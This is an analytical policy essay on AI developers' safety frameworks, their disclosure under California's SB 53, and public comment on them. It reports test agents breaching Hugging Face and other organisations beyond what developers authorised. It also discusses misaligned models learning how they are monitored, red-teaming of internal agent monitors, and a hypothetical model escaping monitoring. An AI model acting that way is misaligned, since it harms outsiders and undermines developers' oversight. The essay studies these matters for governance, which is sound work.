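The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups. A company could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that its framework did not mention the subject. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

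| Group of criteria | Highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. It is probably a fairer benchmark than 100%, because the criteria describe what people expect of industries with decades of experience, while every commitment needed to reach the peer ceiling already appears in some AI company's framework. A typical company could triple its score by copying its competitors. The ranking warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

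Nearly all the frameworks shared some gaps. No company described a real process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list. None defined how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and both made some commitments vaguer. DeepMind's earlier version named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, while the later one referred to an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the later version dropped the number. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards.

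The researchers could see these changes only because the companies had published both versions. They could not tell whether the companies' practices had also changed, since neither company clearly explained the weaker wording. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to justify material changes, which should help a little.

Scores based on documents may not reflect what a company does. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. Another company may have careful staff but score badly because its lawyers are cautious about what it publishes. Rankings also depend on which evidence evaluators count. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers companies' research and other documents, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

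### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of information. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. The researchers asked each company for a report and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI.

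The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the test changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the team replaced many indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so some of the decline reflects the missing reports.

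Even so, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The largest falls in score are also hard to attribute entirely to a stricter test. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025).

The index is only loosely related to internal safety procedures. A few indicators concern protection against theft, risk thresholds and whistleblowers, but none directly covers what an unreleased model may do inside the company. IBM's score of 95 therefore reflects its openness about data and customers much more than how it would control a dangerous model.

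### The first documents under SB 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to the company's announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also describes how Anthropic sorts models into capability tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents. The announcement does not discuss internal use separately, although SB 53 requires the framework itself to do so. Anthropic put the document on a web portal, where early readers found it hard to download or copy text, a small obstacle for anyone who wants to compare versions.

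Some of the more specific facts about internal use have come from documents other than safety frameworks, and Charnock and colleagues collected several of them. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment and which teams handle warnings. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before using the model widely inside the company, and that staff who used it became about four times as productive on average.

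The 24-hour figure is useful because it is specific enough to dispute. Critics can ask whether a day is long enough, or check whether the next model got more or less time. A promise of "appropriate testing before internal use" would give them almost nothing to discuss.

California has not settled how much detail it will expect in published frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail among the choices the state makes as it puts the law into practice. The report came out in November 2026, more than ten months after the publication duty began.

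### Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

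A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while others continue, it loses influence over the technology and the world may be no safer. But a promise to pause only when comfortably ahead gives little protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

The earlier pledge was also less absolute than it looked. SaferAI's researchers quote a passage in version 2.2 that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. The company would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Careful readers of that passage would have been less surprised by version 3.0.

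Anthropic was more open about rewriting its policy than Google DeepMind and xAI were about rewriting theirs, because it published a long explanation. SaferAI's researchers cite it as proof that companies can explain such changes. But the public received the explanation only when the decision was already final. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic's board approved changes in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a few people could object in advance, while customers, outside researchers and everyone else had to wait until afterwards.

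SB 53 probably did not even require Anthropic to explain the change, because the law's duty to justify changes appears to cover the company's compliance framework and not its voluntary policy. In December, Anthropic had written that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but its openness about abandoning this one was largely voluntary.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

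On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. But in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and was treating it as high because it could not rule that out. The framework requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a model with that rating.

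Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the framework also requires special protection against misalignment for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have added that protection before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires the extra safeguards only in narrower circumstances. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report released with the model.

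Both sides have a plausible case. OpenAI had chosen the stricter rating without proof that the model needed it, and companies might respond to a heavy penalty by waiting for proof next time. But OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released the model, too late to help anyone predict what the company would do. If a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour at that point, the legal duty to follow its framework constrains it much less.

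The Midas Project's claim under SB 53 is an accusation, not an official finding, and any investigation by the Attorney General would not have to be public. A court might also have to decide which document OpenAI was bound to follow, because the company has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements.

The way the claim arose supports an objection critics made before the law took effect. As Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out, the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It depends on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The Midas Project could compare published documents, but it could not inspect the safeguards.

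### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time those its framework requires for large-scale internal deployment.

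Anthropic had similar trouble. At the end of July, it disclosed that three of its models, including one for internal use only, had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

In both cases a model went beyond what its developer had authorised, and the developer failed to contain it. SaferAI seems to have identified this weakness earlier, when it scored the 2025 frameworks. The companies were most precise about the information security side of containment, meaning measures to stop people from stealing a model's weights or the model from copying itself out. The peer ceiling for these measures was 74%. The companies were much less precise about what they would do with a model that worked against its developer's intentions, and the median company scored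 6% on this.

Both failures also happened during testing. Frameworks typically use tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and apply their strictest conditions to later steps, such as release or wide internal use. The incidents showed that testing a capable model can itself harm outsiders. Developers therefore also need rules for the test environment. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs were a step in that direction.

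Publishing more procedures probably would not have prevented either incident. The written instructions may be good even if staff set up a test incorrectly, so an outsider would have needed to inspect the test itself, or at least the records of how staff had checked it. The dates of the Hugging Face attack suggest another limit, which is that a company cannot disclose something it has not noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents had probably done it.

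Incidents of this kind will probably recur. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors expect them to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

### Reasons to withhold a procedure

The most familiar reason for secrecy is to prevent evasion. A user who knows what triggers an AI company's monitoring can avoid it, just as someone who has read an agency's enforcement manual can avoid enforcement. Developers also have a worry that agencies did not, because models learn from public text and a misaligned model might learn how its developer watches for misbehaviour.

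Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices from safeguards. Alignment practices shape how a model behaves, for instance by training it on a written set of principles, and describing them rarely exposes a weakness. Safeguards catch particular violations by users or by the model, and their details may be much more sensitive. A developer can disclose that it uses classifiers to screen a model's output but withhold the cases they miss.

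Disclosing security details could also make model weights easier to steal. A description of the locks, networks and approval steps that protect the weights could help an intruder, and a foreign intelligence service could use a list of employees with access to decide whom to approach. The approximate number of these employees would help the public judge how many people could misuse a powerful model, and would be of little use to a spy.

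Competitors may gain too. If a company reveals where it uses models in its training pipeline, a rival can copy the method. If it reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals may feel they have to do the same, which could make a race worse. These are fair objections to publishing exact figures and workflows, but not to publishing a rule that an expert must review certain changes, since a rival gains nothing from knowing it.

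The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure makes internal writing worse. Employees may avoid recording a doubt if they expect to see it in the press. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from METR that companies might examine their governance less closely to avoid finding something they would have to reveal. It is difficult to measure how often this happens. xAI and Google DeepMind published their vaguer frameworks before SB 53 became law, so that law's penalties cannot have caused the vagueness.

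Developers also worry that disclosure will embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep some findings confidential to make companies more cooperative. That may be sensible for an evaluator's first visit, but as a general rule it would protect the companies with the worst practices. A legislature should not treat reputational harm alone as a reason for secrecy.

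Much of the benefit of outside scrutiny doesn't depend on publication. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found weaknesses in non-public versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers, which the companies then improved. These experts needed access and time, and publishing the same details would have added risk without obviously helping to find more flaws.

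### Four categories of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues sort information about an internal model into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They leave the exact line between public and private disclosure to future work. The table covers the questions they list and a few related items, based on their reasoning.

| Category | Public in full | Public in summary | Public after a delay | Regulators and auditors only |
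|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few benchmarks for AI research | How far internal models exceed public ones; share of computing power they use | Which family of models an internal model belongs to | Exact computing figures |
| Usage | Share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Kinds of task; how long models work without human direction | New uses that a rival could copy | Where models work in the pipeline; errors that reviewers missed |
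| Safety mitigations | Scores on tests for misalignment | Types of safeguard; how the company tried to defeat them | Weaknesses, after repair | Monitoring triggers; details of classifiers; weaknesses not yet repaired |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; channels for staff concerns; schedule for reviewing the rules | Number and seniority of people with access; behaviours the company watches for and its planned response | Serious internal incidents, after investigation | Names of people with access; full incident records |

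Capabilities are fairly easy to disclose because companies already publish many benchmark results when they release a model. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies also report scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Disclosing a model's family is more sensitive because it can reveal a new training run months before the product appears. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public a little later.

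The most informative measure of usage may be the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. If it fell from 90% to 20% in a year, the public would learn that the company was trusting its models with far more of the work of building their successors. This share would not show whether the reviews were good. Data on errors that reviewers missed would help, but could also show an attacker where the gaps were, so Charnock and colleagues think it may belong in private summaries. A company could report in broad terms, such as minutes, hours or days, how long its models work without direction.

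Safety mitigations need the most secrecy. A company can still disclose that it tried to make a model fool its monitors, who carried out the attempt, and whether it has fixed any weaknesses it found. A short delay in disclosure gives it time to finish the repairs. An indefinite delay would be hard to justify, because a company could keep a weakness secret by never repairing it. A regulator should probably be able to set a deadline.

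The public could learn the most, at the least risk, from disclosures about governance. For example, publishing a ban on letting a model change its own weights does not make the ban easier to break. A company might point to a competitor's looser rules to claim that its own are good enough, but this can also happen with private information, and publication at least lets others check whether the comparison is fair.

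If a company finds the whole list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the worrying behaviours it watches for and its planned responses, the differences between its internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and human review of the training pipeline. They prefer a regular report to a system card, because a report tied to one model's release can miss research that never leads to a product. They suggest publishing every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. Large developers already have to prepare confidential summaries for California about as often, so a redacted public version should not add much to the burden.

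Charnock and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. They reason that SB 53 makes developers publish a framework, which leaves a written record officials can later use against them. But a published framework describes a company's general approach, and most of the facts about internal use go into confidential filings. Only officials who suspected a false statement in those filings and could check it would find it. Charnock and colleagues accept that a report is hard to verify without access to the models. They welcome METR's first assessment across several companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

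### Who should check a redaction?

Under SB 53, developers choose and justify their own redactions, but readers can't judge the justifications without seeing the redacted text. Someone other than the developer should therefore read the unredacted document.

A state official works for the public but would need a clear legal right to the unredacted text, which California's law does not expressly provide, and enough technical knowledge to tell a real security risk from an invented one. An independent auditor may know more, but the developer usually pays for the audit. Illinois reduces this conflict of interest by forbidding developers to tie an auditor's payment to the result. A court is independent of both, but it is too slow to review every report and would be more useful for disputes.

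It would be reasonable for an auditor to read everything and publish an opinion on the redactions, and for the regulator to settle any disagreement. Suppose a company removes two passages from a report. One gives the number of suspicious questions that leads to a user's suspension. The other records that executives overruled the safety team's advice against a release. The auditor could accept the first redaction and tell the public that the company has a numerical limit and applied it in every case the auditor sampled. The auditor should object to the second, because the passage is embarrassing but would not help a thief or a rival.

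The auditor must also be free to publish its findings. SaferAI's researchers looked for a commitment to let outside evaluators publish without interference, and all twelve companies scored 0%. OpenAI later agreed with Apollo Research that it cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. That is an improvement, but the agreement is a private contract that covers one evaluator for four months.

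### Relying on the regulator

Confidential filings protect sensitive details, but the public then has to rely on the regulator. Suppose a developer sends California's emergency office a confidential summary saying that an internal model has repeatedly escaped its monitoring. The office might demand answers or file the summary without acting on it, and people outside government would hear nothing either way.

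This objection applies even if everyone acts in good faith. An emergency office has many other duties and may lack staff who can tell a careful risk assessment from a superficial one. Experts in the field are scarce and often change employers. Since the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves bring useful knowledge into government, but officials may also end up reviewing the work of former colleagues or future employers. Ziosi and the co-authors accept that California will have to strengthen the evaluation and assessment system its approach depends on.

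The regulator could make its own work easier to check without releasing companies' filings. For each filing, it could publish the date, the number of assessments summarised, whether it asked further questions, and how long the company took to answer. A developer that reported no assessments for three quarters in a row would then attract attention. These records would show that officials had acted, but not whether they had judged the risk correctly. To check that, the public would need someone outside the regulator with full access to the filings, such as an auditor or a legislative committee, who was free to disagree with it openly.

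## Could public comment be extended to private safety rules?

A legislature could require public comment on private safety rules, as Congress already does for stock exchange rules. Comments on exchange rules carry weight mainly because a federal agency can reject the rule. Nobody has that power over an AI developer's framework in the United States, so a comment requirement alone would give the company little reason to listen to critics. Comment periods would also delay revisions, which is a large problem because developers revise their frameworks often. Requiring comment only on changes that loosen a safeguard would avoid much of that delay.

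### Stock exchanges and FINRA

The New York Stock Exchange is a private business, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, is a private nonprofit. Both write rules for other firms and can punish firms that break them. They need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, for most rule changes.

The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets out the procedure for rule changes. An exchange or FINRA files its proposed change with a short statement of basis and purpose, and the SEC publishes a notice and invites comments. Within 45 days of publication, or 90 with an extension, the SEC must approve the change, disapprove it, or open proceedings that can bring the total to 240 days. If the SEC misses the deadline, the change takes effect as if approved.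 The SEC must disapprove a change unless it finds the change consistent with the securities laws, and the SEC says the proposing body has the burden of showing this.

FINRA often takes public comments before filing a proposal with the SEC. Its board can authorise a notice requesting them, and FINRA has lengthened the default comment period from 45 to 60 days. The SEC's later comment period usually lasts 21 days. FINRA says SEC staff typically ask it to respond to the comments, and it may then amend the proposal. The two stages could take 300 days, excluding drafting, though many proposals move faster. The SEC published one FINRA proposal on January 30, 2026, closed comments on February 20, and extended its own deadline to April 30 with FINRA's consent.

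A new fee, an interpretation of an existing rule or a purely administrative change can take effect as soon as it is filed, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it. The SEC (2021) used this power to suspend new fees for a market data feed.

The SEC's process for taking public comment on rules proposed by exchanges and FINRA is the closest existing model for public comment on private rules, but it fits AI developers poorly. Exchanges and FINRA have power over other firms, backed by federal law. A brokerage must also keep written procedures for supervising its own staff, but it doesn't have to publish them or take comments on them. A developer's safety framework looks more like those procedures than like a FINRA rule. The SEC can also measure each proposal against securities law. California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework, so an official reviewing comments on one would have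 no legal basis for agreeing with the critics.

### Chemical plants

A chemical plant that holds more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous substance must send a Risk Management Plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). This threshold is similar to the one in SB 53, which is based on how much computing power a developer uses. The EPA does not approve the plan in advance, and the neighbours have no right to comment on a draft.

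Each plan includes an off-site consequence analysis, which estimates how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach, including in the worst case. Some people feared that terrorists would use these estimates to choose targets if they appeared on the internet. The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) exempted the estimates from FOIA and set fines of up to $1 million a year for officials who disclosed them without authority. It also required the President to weigh the terrorism risk against the incentive that publicity gives companies to prevent accidents. Most plants had to summarise their analysis at a public meeting within 180 days, and any plant could still publish its own.

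The government found that both effects were real, according to EPA's fact sheet on the resulting rules, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000). It decided to provide at least 50 federal reading rooms where anyone with photo identification could read the analyses for up to ten plants a month, plus those for local plants. Visitors could take handwritten notes but no copies. The EPA also planned a service that would tell people whether their home or school might be in a danger zone, without disclosing the analysis. An AI regulator could offer a similar service and, for example, tell a hospital whether a developer's tests had found that a model could attack systems like the hospital's.

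The compromise has not ended the argument. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) traces what happened to other information about the plants:

- In 2017 the EPA decided that plants must give hazard information to anyone who asked, within 45 days, and hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident.
- In 2019 it withdrew the information duty on security grounds but kept the meetings.
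- In 2024 it restored the duty for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, citing studies that found no link between such information and deliberate attacks.
- In February 2026 it proposed to end requests to plants and rely on a government website, without a map and searchable only by county or plant name.

Most of the 2017 rule never took effect, according to the EPA's history of the programme. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental information, objected to the latest proposal partly because the EPA had removed the website in April 2025. People were commenting on changes to a tool they could not use. People commenting on an AI framework would have the same problem if the company redacted the important parts.

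### Nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and must apply to amend its terms. The Atomic Energy Act requires the commission to publish notice of these amendments (NRC, 2023). NRC's *Applications for Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses* (2025), published on December 30, covered requests for several plants, including Braidwood in Illinois and Limerick in Pennsylvania. The public had 30 days to comment, and people whose interests the change might affect had about 60 days to request a hearing. The NRC normally waits 60 days before it issues an amendment. It can act sooner if it finds no significant hazard, and even before the comment period ends if waiting would, for example, force a reactor to shut down.

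The requests contained sensitive information, so the notice gave potential challengers ten days to apply for access to it. An AI regulator could similarly let a qualified critic read a redacted passage under a promise of confidentiality, which would make the critic's comments much better informed.

Security plans are less open. When operators strengthened theirs under orders issued in 2003, the public learned of measures such as increased patrols but not the specifics, according to the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009). In a policy paper, the NRC accepts that people need information about a plant's design and operation to take part meaningfully, but says it has always withheld some of it.

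An operator needs the NRC's prior approval to change its security plan only if the change would make the plan less effective. NRC's *Security Plan Changes* (2024), a guide for inspectors, explains that the operator may make any other change immediately and report it within two months. NRC's *Change to physical security and safeguards contingency plans* applies a similar test to spent fuel storage. The operator first judges whether a change is harmless. Inspectors check afterwards, usually for six to eight hours a year, and look for small changes that add up to a serious one.

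The guide gives an example of a plant with 15 armed responders where the legal minimum is ten. The operator may cut the number to ten without prior approval if its own evaluation shows that the plant can still detect and stop an attack. A one-third cut can count as no loss of effectiveness because the NRC measures it against the legal minimum. AI law has no such minimum, so a regulator would have to measure a change against the developer's previous promise. That would be stricter in one way but would favour companies that had promised little.

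People who can't see a security plan can still argue about the general rules behind it. The NRC proposed a major revision of its security regulations on June 23, 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized it the same day in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), claiming that it would let plant owners dramatically weaken their defences.

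Airlines need a federal certificate too, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews their main manuals, generally without public comment. The way aviation handles reports of mistakes is more instructive. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and others, removed identifying details and put many of the reports in a public database. The FAA generally imposes no penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Congress also lets the FAA withhold safety information that companies volunteer if disclosure would discourage them from providing it.

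This arrangement is a good reason to keep an AI employee's report of a near miss confidential, but it gives little reason to hide the procedure the employee failed to follow, because publishing a rule does not expose anyone who admits to breaking it.

| Industry | Legal basis for the duty | Can the public comment before a change? | What is usually withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges and FINRA | Registration and power over other firms; the SEC can reject a rule | Yes, for most rules | Little of the rule's text |
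| Chemical plants | A statute covering anyone who holds enough of a dangerous substance | No | Worst-case analyses, except in reading rooms |
| Nuclear plants | A licence; the NRC can refuse an amendment | Yes, for licence amendments | Details of security plans |
| Airlines | A certificate; the FAA can reject important procedures | Generally no | Voluntary safety reports in identifiable form |

AI developers most resemble the chemical plants, because they have neither a licence nor delegated power over other companies. The chemical precedent supports a duty to publish and perhaps a duty to hold a public meeting after a serious incident, which would be fairly cheap. A legislature would have to give a regulator new authority before public comments could stop a change to a developer's safety procedures.

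### The case for public duties

Legal scholars argued for putting public duties on powerful private bodies long before frontier safety frameworks existed. In *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003), Jody Freeman responded to critics who feared that governments would escape public accountability by hiring private firms. She argued that a government could make firms accept public obligations as a condition of its contracts, which she called "publicization". A federal agency could do this by buying models only from developers that take public comments on their safety frameworks. But a developer can refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

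Online platforms settle disputes much as courts do, for example when a marketplace suspends a seller. Rory Van Loo's *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (2021) argues that the law should make them follow fair procedures. This argument applies quite directly to a researcher who loses access to a model after a false alarm. It gives less support to public comment, because appealing a decision about one account is different from having a say in a general rule.

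The better argument for public comment is that a developer's safety rules affect people who are not its customers. Customers who dislike the rules can buy from someone else, but a person whom an engineered virus might infect cannot opt out of the risk and has no contract, shares or vote through which to influence the company. A legislature can act on that concern even though the developer is not a state actor.

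There is also the practical benefit that outsiders catch mistakes, as readers did with the ambiguous threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Who comments, and does it matter?

Notice and comment tends to favour organised industries. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examined about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments. It found that agencies tended to change final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, with no similar effect for other commenters. This does not prove regulatory capture, because businesses may simply have sent more useful technical information, but it suggests that opening a process to everyone won't give everyone equal influence.

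Much of the influence on a rule comes before the public comment period. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), and found that industry had vastly more contact with the agency than public interest groups did before it published a proposal. An AI developer would probably also hear from its large customers and investors before the public saw a draft.

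Competitors would also comment, and might ask for rules that raise a rival's costs rather than improve safety. The SEC's *Comments on FINRA Rulemaking*, a docket on a proposal about how brokers communicate with the public, includes comments from executives of financial and technology companies. SEC staff also met with an association of fund managers. These people know the subject well enough to make useful comments, but their financial stake also makes those comments suspect.

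Fake comments are a further problem. When the Federal Communications Commission reconsidered its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's Attorney General later concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Language models make such campaigns cheaper and fake comments harder to recognise. The best defence is to treat comments as arguments instead of votes. A comment from one engineer who spots a gap in a threshold should count for more than a million identical letters, and a company can acknowledge a repeated argument once.

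Estimates of delay vary. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample was small, and these times included drafting and internal reviews that a company would not need. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) found the usual claims that procedural requirements paralyse agencies to be overstated. A process for AI documents can also be fairly quick. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that informed SB 53, appeared as a draft on March 18, 2025, and in final form 91 days later, with a summary of feedback and changes.

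The hardest objection is that a developer could collect comments and ignore them. Federal agencies answer significant comments partly because a court may otherwise strike down the rule, and FINRA answers them because the SEC may refuse approval. A developer that faced neither risk could send every critic the same reply. The comments would still be on record, so if a safeguard later failed in a way that a commenter had predicted, the company could hardly claim that nobody had warned it. This might matter in a lawsuit or to a legislature, but it would come too late to protect anyone the failure had harmed.

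### Developers' own experiments

Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The organisers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training, and trained a small model on it. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. In tests, the model showed less social bias than a comparison model trained on Anthropic's principles and did about as well at mathematics and language understanding.

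In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the public constitution, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models. The change was small, since Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution as a whole.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge model responses, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined or postponed others.

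Both companies chose the participants, the questions and the changes. A representative sample is harder for an organised group to dominate than an open comment process. But neither company asked participants when it should delay a release or how many employees should approve it. Ordinary citizens can say a good deal about the values a chatbot should reflect, but monitoring an internal model requires more specialised knowledge. On that subject, the public may be more useful in deciding how much risk is acceptable than in choosing the monitoring method.

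### A timing example

Anthropic's recent revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy give some idea of how a comment period would affect a developer. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, version 3.1 followed on April 2, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. If the company numbered its versions consecutively, it revised the policy four times in 134 days, or about once every 34 days.

A law could require 60 days for comments and another 30 for the company to answer them. Under that rule, if Anthropic had published version 3.0 as a draft on February 24, comments would have closed on April 25, and the company could have adopted the policy on May 25. The readers who noticed the ambiguous threshold could have commented in time, and Anthropic could have corrected it in the final text instead of issuing version 3.1.

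The same procedure looks much worse if it applies to every revision. Five successive versions, at 90 days each, would take 450 days, so version 3.4 would have arrived on May 20, 2027 instead of July 8, 2026. Anthropic would combine some of the changes, and a sensible law would exempt minor corrections such as spelling fixes. But 90 days is still nearly three times the average interval between these revisions.

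### Three designs

In the first design, the public comments before a developer adopts a rule, much like federal rulemaking. In the second, a change takes effect at once and the public comments afterwards, similar to how the SEC handles fees. The third requires advance comment only when a developer loosens a safeguard, a condition taken from nuclear security.

| Design | When a change takes effect | Main advantage | Main weakness |
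|---|---|---|---|
| Comment before adoption | After comments and answers, about 90 days in the example | Critics can influence the text before anyone relies on it | It delays improvements as well as retreats |
| Comment after adoption | Immediately | It never delays a repair | The company has already committed itself |
| Comment only on loosening | About 90 days for loosening; immediately for everything else | The delay falls on the changes most likely to increase risk | Someone must decide what counts as loosening |

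Public comment before adoption makes the most sense for a developer's first framework and for large scheduled revisions. SB 53 already requires a review every year, so a company could collect its less urgent changes and publish them together as a draft. Planning for one 90-day wait a year would be much easier than planning for a series of unexpected ones.

Taking public comment after a change is adopted would burden developers the least. But it would need something like the SEC's power to suspend a change within 60 days, because a company that has retrained its staff and announced a product is unlikely to reverse the change over a critical letter. Even suspension might come too late, since a developer cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded, whereas an exchange can refund a fee.

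Requiring public comment only when a developer loosens its rules fits the evidence best. This would have delayed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, but would have let the company fix a failed safeguard the same day. The difficulty is defining loosening. For example, replacing human reviewers with software might catch more violations but miss the unusual ones. A reader who had assumed that the threshold referred to researchers' productivity could even call the correction in version 3.1 a loosening. The nuclear example suggests letting the developer judge first whether a change loosens its rules, requiring it to report every change, and having a regulator check whether small loosenings are adding up. The law could treat unclear cases as loosening.

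This design could also discourage companies from adopting strict safeguards, because dropping them later would be harder. A law could reduce that problem by letting a developer label a new safeguard as a trial and end it without a comment period after, say, six months. Developers would also need an exception for a safeguard that was doing harm, such as a filter that stopped doctors from asking about poisons. A competitor's product launch should not be grounds for an exception, or companies would use it whenever they were in a hurry.

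If a procedure is confidential, the public could comment only on a summary of it. For example, a developer that wanted to allow more suspicious questions before suspending a user could announce that it planned to suspend fewer users and explain why. A regulator with power to refuse the change would review the exact number privately.
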